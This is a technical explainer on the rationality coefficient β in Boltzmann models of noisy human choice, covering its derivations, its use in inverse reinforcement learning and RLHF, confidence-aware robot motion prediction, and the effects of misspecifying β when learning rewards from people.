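# The rationality coefficient β in Boltzmann models of noisy human choice

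## The Boltzmann choice model and what β controls

The Boltzmann model of choice is a formula for the probability that a person will pick each of several options, given how much each is worth to them. Better options are more likely to be picked, but every option has some chance. The rationality coefficient β, a non-negative number, sets how closely choices follow worth. Roboticists use the formula to predict where people will move, and AI researchers use it in reverse, to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

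Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour requires some allowance for mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use the example of a person who walks to work by one of three routes, A, B or C. Suppose this person takes B on four mornings and A on the fifth. A model of perfect choice gives probability zero to everything except the best option, so it can explain these choices only if A and B are worth exactly the same. A system that uses this model and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will therefore assign probability zero to either route being better than the other, and no later evidence can raise that probability.

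A reward function represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each state, action or outcome. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reward learning is a broader term that covers learning from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward function learned from people's comparisons of outputs. All of these methods need an assumption about how choices depend on reward, and the Boltzmann formula is the usual one.

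### One choice among several

Write r(a) for the reward of option a. The probability of choosing a is then

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(a′)),

where the sum runs over every available option a′. The exponential turns each reward into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. Let routes A, B and C have rewards 4, 5 and 1. At β = 1 the weights are about 54.6, 148.4 and 2.7, which total 205.7, so B gets 148.4/205.7, or 72%.

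| β | Route A (reward 4) | Route B (reward 5) | Route C (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 1 | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 0 |

At β = 0, reward has no influence on choice, and as β grows, the model approaches perfect choice. In between, mistakes are less likely the more reward they lose. The odds of B over A are exp(β × 1), and the odds of B over C are exp(β × 4). In a cruder model, where the person chooses at random one time in ten, they would mistakenly take the bad route C as often as route A, which is nearly as good as B.

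β also sets how much an observer learns from a single choice. Compare the hypothesis that the rewards are 4, 5 and 1 with a rival that swaps A and B. Seeing the person take A favours the rival by a factor of exp(β), which is 1.1 at β = 0.1, 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. An observer who assumes a high β treats one morning's walk as strong evidence, and one who assumes a low β barely moves.

Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to the reward of all three routes leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the rewards changes them. If the rewards double to 8, 10 and 2 while β stays at 1, B's share rises to 88%, the same as with the original rewards at β = 2. Because β and r appear in the formula only as a product, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) concludes that choice data can identify only that product. A value of β is therefore meaningful only for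 a given reward scale. If the reward unit changes from minutes saved to seconds saved, β must be divided by 60 to keep the predictions the same. Two studies that both report β = 1 may therefore be describing people of very different reliability.

The formula comes from a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959 in *Individual Choice Behavior*. The rule requires the ratio between the probabilities of two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. If roadworks close route C, the person should still favour B over A by 2.7 to 1. Pitis retraces the short argument from this rule to the exponential. Suppose the ratio for two options is a function ψ(d) of the difference d between their rewards. The ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C, so ψ(−1) × ψ(4) = ψ(3), and likewise for any other rewards. The only increasing functions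 that satisfy this are exp(βd), where β can be any positive number.

The Boltzmann model can also be derived from noise in perception. Suppose a person sees each option's value, multiplied by β, with a random error added, and chooses the option that looks best. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes. β is then a ratio of signal to noise. Other error distributions give other formulas. Marketing researchers widely use models of this kind, called random-utility models, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

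### Sequences of choices

Most behaviour of interest is a string of actions, and the worth of a step depends on where it leads. The sequential form of the model replaces reward with the Q-value, the total future reward expected from taking an action now and following a stated policy afterwards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In situation s,

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)).

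The stated policy is usually the optimal one, which is slightly odd because the model allows the person to make a mistake at this step but values the step as if no more mistakes would follow. A fixed β also does not describe someone who is still learning what the options are worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats that case separately by letting the person's reward estimates converge to the true values over time.

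In cognitive science, *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) used this kind of model to explain how people infer one another's goals. It proposed that observers expect others to plan approximately rationally, and work back from their actions to the goals that would explain them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) had already applied a similar idea to machines. Because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, it keeps a probability for each candidate. It allows for mistakes by the demonstrator by giving each observed action a likelihood proportional to the exponential of a constant times its optimal Q-value. It then multiplies the likelihoods across steps and combines the result with a prior by Bayes' rule.

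Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to applying the formula one action at a time and applied it to whole trajectories instead. The probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and the denominator sums over all possible paths. Their example has three equally good paths, two of which share their opening stretch. Normalising over paths gives each a probability of one third. Normalising over actions splits the probability evenly at each fork, so the two paths that start together get 25% each and the other gets 50%.

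Suppose that in the walking example routes A and B share a first street, C turns off at once, and β = 0.1. At the first corner, the action-based model compares the best route down the shared street, worth 5, with C, worth 1, and sends the person to C 40% of the time. Route B gets 31% and A gets 28%, so the worst route is the most likely even though the better turning is more likely at every corner. Normalising over whole routes instead gives C the 26% shown in the table. At β = 1 the two forms nearly agree on C (1.8% against 1.3%), so the choice between them matters most when the model treats people as unreliable.

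Ziebart and colleagues tested both forms on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips kept back from training, the most likely path under the whole-path model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of its distance, slightly more than the 77.3% for the action-based model. The models differed more in the probability they gave to the routes drivers took. The average log probability was −6.85 for the whole-path model and −7.91 for the action-based model, a difference equivalent to a factor of nearly three in probability.

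A computer can apply the whole-path model one corner at a time, without listing every path, by scoring each street with (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q). This is a soft version of the maximum, so a street scores higher when several decent routes continue from it. The corner-by-corner calculation matches the whole-path model exactly when actions have predictable results, but Ziebart and colleagues had to approximate when results depended on chance.

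### Comparisons between two outputs

With only two options the formula simplifies. The probability that a person prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(x) − r(y)))).

At β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. RLHF relies on it. Annotators mark the better of two responses to a prompt, and the developer fits a reward function that makes those choices probable. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extend the idea to other kinds of feedback. They treat a correction to a robot's arm, a spoken instruction or a press of the off switch as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options that the person may never have seen listed. On this view, someone who switches a robot off has compared the robot standing still with what it was about to do.

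Kaufmann and colleagues observe that RLHF commonly uses the model with β set to 1. Because β is tied to the scale of the reward, this convention mainly fixes the unit of reward and is less of a psychological claim than it looks. With β at 1, annotators choose the better of two responses one unit apart 73% of the time. The convention causes problems only when β differs between people or between questions, which affects how researchers fit β.

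### Two justifications for the formula

Jeon and colleagues offer an argument from ignorance. Suppose all that an observer knows about a person is the average reward that the person's choices achieve, which falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many probability distributions have that average. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out one, on the ground that any other would build in information the observer does not have. So the task is to maximise

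−Σ p(a) log p(a), subject to Σ p(a) r(a) = max r − ε and Σ p(a) = 1.

Attach a multiplier β to the reward constraint and μ to the other, and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

−log p(a) − 1 + β r(a) + μ = 0, so p(a) = exp(μ − 1) × exp(β r(a)).

The constant exp(μ − 1) normalizes the probabilities so that they sum to one, which gives the Boltzmann formula. β is the multiplier, and each shortfall corresponds to one value of β. In the walking example, a shortfall of 0.32 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 1.67, which random choice produces, gives β = 0. A person who did worse than random would need a negative β, so restricting β to zero and above assumes that people do no worse than random.

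Jeon and colleagues present this as a model of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. The match is loose, because Simon's satisficer takes an option above some threshold, whereas the derivation constrains only the average reward. Somebody who walks route A every day has an average reward of 4, and the maximum-entropy distribution with that average (β ≈ 0.27) gives route C a 16% chance, even though that person never takes it. The derivation justifies the formula only for an observer who knows nothing but the average, so it doesn't justify keeping the formula once the observer has seen a pattern in the choices.

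Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, make a claim about the person instead. Finding the best option takes effort, and a sensible person stops when more effort would not pay. They start from a default p₀, the probabilities with which the person would act without thinking, and charge for every departure from it. If the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on their probabilities, adds up over successive steps and varies monotonically with probability, then it must be logarithmic. The person therefore maximises

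Σ p(a) r(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a)),

and the solution is p(a) proportional to p₀(a) exp(β r(a)). Here 1/β is the price of information. Take β = 1 and a default that treats the three routes equally. Always finding B earns 5 but costs 1.10 in effort, which leaves 3.90. The Boltzmann probabilities earn only 4.68 on average but cost 0.45, which leaves 4.23. Choosing blindly costs nothing and earns 3.33.

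The ordinary formula is the special case in which the default is uniform. If habit alone would send the person down route A 80% of the time, with 10% each for B and C, then at β = 1 the person still takes A on 74% of mornings, and an observer who ignores the habit will wrongly conclude that A is the best route. The effort may stand for time, money or attention, but the Boltzmann rule follows only if the penalty for effort takes this logarithmic form and the person balances effort against utility perfectly. Other penalties lead to other choice rules. Unlike maximum entropy, this account predicts that β will rise when thinking becomes easier.

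### Other symbols, and another β

Notation varies between papers. Ramachandran and Amir write α instead of β and describe it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, which is close to the later reading of β as a robot's confidence in its own model. Their 1/α is a temperature, a term from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution describes how heat spreads particles over energy levels. A higher temperature means more randomness, so it corresponds to a lower β, and Laidlaw and Dragan therefore also call the rationality coefficient "inverse temperature". Some authors call β itself a temperature, which reverses the meaning. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues divide Q-values by a parameter λ that they call an inverse temperature, although choices in their model become more random as λ rises. Readers can tell which convention a paper uses by checking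 whether the symbol multiplies or divides the value. Ziebart and colleagues have no such symbol because they learn the reward weights from data, and the weights absorb it.

RLHF adds a different kind of β. After fitting the reward function, developers train the language model to score well on it while penalising drift from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same system. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write the strength of that penalty as 1/β, while other authors write it as β. The best policy under the penalty has the same mathematical form as Ortega and Braun's solution, with the reference model in place of habit, so the two βs are easy to confuse. The developer chooses this β to control how far training moves the model, whereas the rationality coefficient is an assumption about the annotators. The two interact through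 the scale of the reward. A developer who assumes β = 2 for the annotators instead of 1 will fit rewards half as large to the same comparisons, and if the penalty is unchanged, the trained model will stay closer to the reference model.

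## Estimating β in real time as a robot's confidence in its predictions

In most of the work described so far, β is a property of the person making the choices. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats it as a property of the observer's model. In the paper's example, a small drone crosses a room while a woman walks towards a known goal. The drone's software predicts that she will walk straight there, but she steps aside to avoid spilled coffee that the drone cannot detect. If β is high, the model gives the sidestep almost no probability. On the traditional reading she has behaved irrationally, but her choice was sensible and the error is in the model, which leaves out the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore call β "model confidence", meaning how well the model explains what the person is currently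 doing.

When β measures the robot's confidence in its model, the formula is the same, but the robot has to keep re-estimating β because the model's accuracy can change within seconds. Accuracy falls when the woman reaches the spill and recovers once she is past it. A designer who treats β as a personal trait can measure it once and keep that value. The robot doesn't need to know what its model is missing. Whether the woman is avoiding a spill or pacing while on the phone, her movements become improbable under the model, and β falls.

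### Updating the belief

In the walking example, the value of a step is minus the total distance the person would then have to walk to reach the goal, so only detours lose value. The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each time it measures a movement a from position s, it applies Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(a | s, β) b(β) / Σ P(a | s, β′) b(β′),

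where P(a | s, β) is the Boltzmann probability of the movement and the sum runs over all the β values. Ten values are few enough for the robot to repeat this many times a second.

Suppose a person can go straight, which has value 0, or sidestep left or right, each of which has value −1. The robot considers only β = 0.05 and β = 10, and starts by assigning them equal probability.

| Movement | Probability if β = 0.05 | Probability if β = 10 |
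|---|---|---|
| Straight | 34.5% | 99.99% |
| Sidestep left | 32.8% | 0.0045% |
| Sidestep right | 32.8% | 0.0045% |

If the person sidesteps left, the odds shift towards β = 0.05 by a factor of about 7,200, which raises its probability to over 99.9%. If she goes straight instead, the odds shift towards β = 10 by a factor of only 2.9, which raises its probability to 74%. A sidestep is much stronger evidence because someone with β = 10 almost never sidesteps, whereas someone with β = 0.05 moves almost at random and still goes straight about a third of the time. After one sidestep, it takes nine straight steps for β = 10 to become more probable again. This bias is useful for collision avoidance because the robot loses confidence in its model quickly and regains it slowly. A finer set of β values can also describe intermediate cases. For example, a β of about 2.9 best fits someone who sidesteps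 on one step in ten.

Nine steps may still be too slow, and after a long straight walk the robot would have so much evidence for a high β that it might not react to a sidestep at all. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift back towards uniform between observations, so that old evidence fades. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) gives an explicit rule for this, in which β is redrawn from the starting belief with probability ε before each observation and otherwise keeps its value. With ε = 0.1, the recovery in the illustration takes three straight steps instead of nine. The drawback of a larger ε is that the robot also forgets a genuine problem sooner.

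Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, calculated how long a similar recovery could take. Their robot starts out 90% sure that a person is moving in random directions, when she is actually walking roughly straight. If she walks exactly straight, the robot needs 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure that she is a straight walker. If she keeps veering by 15 degrees, the least informative course that they still counted as likely for a straight walker, it needs 11.2 seconds.

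A person may also look irrational because the robot assumes the wrong goal. For example, if the robot's model has her going to the door, walking to the window looks like a mistake. Fisac and colleagues handle this by updating β and the goal together, with one probability for each pair. With ten values of β and four goals, the robot tracks 40 probabilities. If the person heads for the window, the robot shifts probability to the pairs that combine the window with a high β. If she heads somewhere that is not on the list, her movements fit none of the goals well, and the robot shifts probability to low values of β for all of them. When a model has too many unknowns for this, the robot can keep a single best estimate of them and update only β. A fall in β is then also a sign that the estimate needs revising.

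### From belief to flight path

To predict where the person will be, the software starts from her current position, spreads probability over her possible next positions according to the Boltzmann formula, and repeats this for each later time step. It does this for every β and averages the results, weighting each by the current probability of that β. The predictions concentrate along a narrow path towards the goal when β is high and spread over a wide area when it is low.

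The planner then checks candidate flight paths against this prediction. Drones don't follow their plans exactly, so Fisac and colleagues use an existing method, FaSTrack, to calculate in advance the furthest the drone can stray from its plan, given limits on disturbances such as wind. For each moment on a path, the planner expands a 0.3-metre square by this margin and calculates the total probability that the person will be inside. If that probability exceeds 1% at any moment, the planner rejects the path. The robot repeats the whole process as new measurements arrive.

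### The 2018 test

Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 16 people walking once in each of three settings, for 48 walks in total. They then replayed the walks while a simulated drone flew to its own goal. They compared the adaptive method with two robots that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and one at 10. They measured safety by the smallest distance between drone and person, and efficiency by the drone's travel time.

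In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, so the model was complete. Adapting β made little difference. All three robots kept similar distances and took similar times, although Fisac and colleagues had expected the one with β = 0.05 to be slower.

In the second setting, people had to walk around a spill that the robot did not know about. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while both fixed-β robots came closer. It also reached its goal sooner than either of them.

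In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. The three robots kept similar distances from the people, so adapting β did not improve safety, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster than the others.

The robot with β = 0.05 came closer to people in the spill setting, which is surprising because a low β is supposed to make a robot cautious. This is possibly because its predictions spread the probability too thinly. A person who is equally likely to be anywhere within three metres has only a 0.3% chance of being in a particular 0.3-metre square, which is below the 1% limit even though she could easily walk there. Bajcsy's analysis supports this explanation, because as the low-β predictor looked further ahead, the places it gave more than a 1% chance made up a shrinking share of those the person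 could reach.

The test supports adapting β over fixing it at either extreme. Fisac and colleagues did not try a fixed value in between, so the test does not show how much of the gain a well-chosen constant would have achieved.

### How strong the safety guarantee is

Fisac and colleagues say their method provides a "probabilistic safety certificate". It gives a worst-case bound on the drone's own motion, but a weaker guarantee about the person. The 1% limit is meant to apply to a whole flight path, and calculating the collision probability for a path exactly would require tracking every route the person might take. Treating the moments as independent would greatly overstate the risk, because someone out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a tenth of a second later. The planner instead uses the highest collision probability at any single moment.

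This figure can never be higher than the true risk for the whole path, and it may be much lower. Suppose a path has a 0.9% chance of collision at each of ten moments. If the same few routes cause the danger every time, the total risk is 0.9%. If a different set of routes causes it each time, the total is 9%. The planner accepts the path in both cases. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, but reply that the robot keeps replanning, so it can abandon a path as the estimated danger rises. That is a reasonable defence for a slow drone with room to turn, but it doesn't make 1% an upper limit on the path's collision risk.

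The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), is more careful, claiming only that the robot's paths are collision-free with a chosen probability "to a good approximation". It also relates the method to the most cautious alternative, which is to avoid every place the person could physically reach. That would be safe, but in a small room it can leave the robot with no path at all. Bajcsy's thesis, which includes material from both papers, explains that when the person behaves unexpectedly, β falls and the robot avoids more of those places. She notes that this analysis "will not constitute a formal safety guarantee".

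Any guarantee also depends on the model of the person, because a low β spreads probability only over movements that the model includes. The drone's model assumes that people stand still or walk at a speed estimated from recent measurements. Someone who breaks into a run can therefore leave the predicted region, whatever the value of β, until the speed estimate catches up. The robot also lowers its estimate of β only after the person has done something unexpected, so a confident robot is unprepared for the first sidestep.

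The model also assumes that people do not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues argue that this assumption is cautious, because a person who tries to avoid the drone makes a collision less likely. This is often true, but avoidance can fail, as when two pedestrians meet in a corridor and step to the same side. The 2018 comparison could not reveal such problems, because it used recordings of walkers, who could not react to the simulated drone.

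### Corrections that the robot cannot represent

The same idea applies when a robot learns what people want. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot's reward function has a term for distance from the table but none for distance from people. If the robot assumes a fixed β, it will interpret the push as a wish about the table and change its behaviour in a way she didn't ask for.

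Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect such cases by asking whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot observed. Let u be the actual push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is

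β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. If she pushes straight down, u is close to u* and β is high, so she probably does care about the table. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm happens to drop a little, most of her effort was wasted as far as the table is concerned, and β is low. To calibrate the method, the researchers asked 12 people to correct specified features, some of which the robot could represent and some of which it could not. The robot uses these data to turn each β into a probability that it has understood the correction, and it learns less from the correction when that probability is low.

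In another study, 12 new participants corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. When the correction concerned a feature in the robot's model, the adaptive and fixed-β methods did equally well. When it concerned a feature missing from the model, the adaptive robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the adaptive robot, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. Although the adaptive robot avoids learning the wrong thing from such a correction, it still cannot learn the missing feature.

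A low β is also an imperfect sign that the robot lacks the feature a person cares about. In experiments with full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. It did have one for distance from a laptop, and because some of the paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, it concluded with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's reward function favoured lowering the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations let the robot identify the correct preference.

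More varied data helps with both errors, but Bobu and colleagues point out that the method still cannot show whether a low β means that the robot lacks the relevant feature or that the Boltzmann formula itself describes the person badly. The problem also gets harder as reward functions become more flexible, because a flexible one can fit almost any single correction.

### Later predictors

Bansal and colleagues instead account for the fact that the model may be wrong by using it only to rule out actions whose probability falls below a threshold. They treat all the remaining actions as equally possible, and the robot avoids every place the person could reach through some sequence of them. The robot therefore treats an action with a probability of 20% the same as one with 60%, as long as both pass the threshold.

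In their main example, the robot knows of two goals, and the person walks to a third one midway between them. A standard Bayesian predictor gives too little probability to the space straight ahead, and the robot collides with the person. The threshold method keeps that space in its prediction, and the robot goes round. The standard predictor in this comparison used a fixed amount of randomness, so the collision is evidence against fixed confidence but little evidence about adaptive β, which would probably have widened the prediction as the person advanced between the goals. The threshold also has to be chosen well, because one that is too high rules out things that people really do. The same researchers developed this line of work in a journal article, *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021).

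Other extensions deal with people who respond to those around them. One demonstration in Bajcsy's thesis has two people step around each other, which the model does not account for. The predictions widen while they pass, and one of two drones waits until the way is clear. The thesis also applies model confidence to game-theoretic models, in which each driver's best action depends on what the other does. A robot car joining a roundabout estimates whether a human driver is making room for it. If so, it merges with a smaller safety margin. If the driver stops fitting the model, the car returns to the margin that would protect it from a driver trying to cause a crash. In simulation, a version that could not detect this mismatch had a collision.

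The most recent successor, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), mainly makes the original method faster. It updates β and the goal jointly, as in 2018, but predicts movement by simulating 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. A prediction for one person takes about 8 milliseconds, which is 300 times faster than a basic version on an ordinary processor and about 29 times faster than an optimised one.

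Lu and colleagues tested the system with a wheeled robot and up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. With several people present, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The researchers therefore ruled out fast movements for anyone the camera saw standing still. This frees up space, but if a bystander suddenly strides off, then until the camera registers the movement, the predictions don't allow for it at any value of β. Their planner was also more permissive than the one from 2018, because it penalised paths only when the collision probability reached 10%.

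The robot had some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They also saw people often change course in response to the robot, although the model still assumes they won't.

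## Choosing or fitting β when learning rewards from people

A robot that predicts how a person will walk can estimate β from their movements because its designers have already set the reward for each step. In reward learning, the rewards are also unknown, and people's choices reveal only the product of β and the rewards. If people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, β = 0.1 with rewards ten units apart fits as well as β = 1 with rewards one unit apart, and asking more people does not show which is correct.

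Researchers can separate β from the scale of reward by fixing that scale in advance, or by telling people which reward to pursue and measuring how reliably they pursue it. They can estimate the ratio between two people's β values without either step if both people want the same thing. For example, if one annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time and the other picks it 95% of the time, the second annotator's β is about three times as high, whatever the unit of reward.

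### A wrong β with unlimited data

A learner that assumes the wrong β can still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner with so much data that it knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each situation. They ask whether the reward it infers ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. If the person has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner can reproduce her behaviour by doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

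Skalse and Abate prove that the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates by this standard is a wrong assumed β, and even then the person's actual β must be the same in every situation. Suppose someone makes two unrelated decisions. She takes the first carefully (β = 2), and the better option is worth 1 more than the worse one. She rushes the second (β = 0.5), where the better option is worth 3 more. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both will infer differences of 2 and 1.5. It will conclude that getting only the first decision right is better than getting only the second right, when the opposite is true.

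The learner in this example still knows which option is better in each decision, so it meets a weaker standard, which requires only that the inferred reward have the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate show that a learner using the Boltzmann model meets this standard for any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely ones in every situation. β can vary, and the probabilities need not follow the exponential formula. The learner goes wrong when the person's most frequent action in some situation is a mistake. A learner that assumes perfect choice is not robust to such departures from its assumption under either standard.

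The learner meets neither standard if it has the wrong discount rate (how much less a person values later rewards) or the wrong model of what actions lead to. This matters in practice because designers tend to pick the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. The standards require an exact match, so a small error in the rate could in principle fail them and still do little harm. But a follow-up paper that measures the size of the errors, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), concludes that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

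### A wrong β with little data

A wrong β can badly mislead a system that has to learn from a handful of responses, as many do. Suppose a person with β = 0.5 chooses repeatedly between two routes, one worth a unit more than the other. She picks the better route 62% of the time, so in five choices there is a 28% chance that she picks the worse one more often. Suppose she picks the worse one three times out of five. A learner that is given the size of the difference but not its direction, and assumes β = 0.5, will assign 62% probability to the wrong conclusion. If it assumes β = 5, it will assign 99.3%. After 500 choices, she will almost certainly have picked the better route more often, and the learner will reach the right conclusion with either value of β.

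Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) make the general argument in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that each mistake a person makes counts exponentially more against the true reward as the assumed β rises. If a person's choice falls short of the best option by an amount Δ, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the true reward. A higher β also makes the learner more confident, whether or not it is right, by concentrating its belief on fewer reward functions.

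They also argue that underestimating β does no harm when the person never errs, because the true reward then explains her choices as well as any other reward does. This claim is too strong, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If someone always takes route B in the walking example, then at β = 1 the true rewards of 4, 5 and 1 give that choice a probability of 72%, but rewards of 1, 5 and 1 give it 96%. The false rewards fit better, but they also make route B the best choice, so a system that acted on them would still do the right thing. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, underestimating β likewise made the inferred reward values less accurate but hardly affected the behaviour based on them. Underestimating β is harmless only up to a point, since a learner that assumes β = 0 learns nothing.

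These findings don't contradict the theorem, because they concern small samples. Skalse and Abate also let their learner compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, which Ghosal and colleagues' learner couldn't do because they considered only reward functions of a fixed overall size.

### Calibrating β against a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a reward function to pursue and choosing the β that made their responses most probable. For a single choice c, this means maximising

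β r(c) − log Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the available options. For repeated choices from the same options, the best β is the one at which the model's average reward equals the person's, as in the maximum-entropy derivation. Someone who makes no mistakes gets an infinite β, so a short calibration can badly overestimate a careful person.

In simulations, learners had to infer how much a person valued each of four tile colours on a ten-by-ten grid. One learner first calibrated β using 20 responses (five for each of four known rewards), then inferred the unknown reward from five more. When the simulated person was very unreliable, this learner did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β. The learner that assumed β = 1 did not get 20 extra responses about the unknown reward, so the comparison shows that knowing β helps, but not whether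 calibration is the best use of a person's time. Calibration makes more sense if the same person will later teach the system many different things.

People also err in predictable ways, so Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who had a bias in addition to ordinary noise. Calibrating β helped when the simulated person was myopic, meaning that she gave too little weight to later rewards, but not when she was optimistic, meaning that she overestimated the chance of good outcomes. This was partly because the best-fitting β for a myopic person was about the same for every reward function, so the calibrated value also suited the unknown reward. For an optimistic person it varied more, and with extreme optimism the Boltzmann formula fitted badly under every reward function they tried. With severe myopia, the formula fitted the behaviour well, but about equally well under every candidate reward,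 so one could no longer infer from the choices what the person wanted.

β also affects which questions are worth asking. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, so it might seem bound to carry more information than a choice between two. In the simulations this was true at high β, but at low β comparisons were more informative. Suppose that only 2 of 100 possible paths reveal much about what a person wants. If her β is close to zero, she will demonstrate one of those two only about 2% of the time, whereas a comparison can offer her exactly those two.

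A system that chooses its own questions uses β both to pick a question and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, the person had a β of 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. When the system assumed β = 1 for everything, most of the harm came from asking the wrong kind of question.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. To make demonstrations hard, the researchers had participants steer a marker with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if they did nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's responses for the other four.

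Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. Participants were pursuing rewards displayed on a screen, and people expressing their own preferences may be more or less reliable. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that it is often hard to give people a calibration reward in practice.

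They advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different learning method. They simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from nearly random to nearly perfect, and trained the learner on every pairing of true and assumed β. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. When data were scarce, the learner did best with an assumed β below the true one, and overall a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. The test measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action compared with the demonstrator. All the demonstrators followed the Boltzmann formula, so the result does not cover people with systematic biases.

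### A separate β for each annotator

When several people provide the data, a developer could give each person a separate β, so that careful annotators count for more. This works best if reliability depends on the person, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, present evidence that it mostly does not. They analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system on a 100-point scale. When the same annotator rated two requests that differed only in wording, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases.

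To find the source of this inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. In their statistical model, differences between topics accounted for about half of the variation in this ratio, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not a stable personal trait that developers could screen for.

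The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Dividing by each person's own variation removes differences in overall noisiness, which a personal β would capture. Real differences between requests also raise the ratio, so a topic with both mild and extreme requests will score high for inconsistency even if everyone rates them carefully. The results still give a reason to doubt that one β per person is enough, because the same annotator can be steady on one topic and erratic on another.

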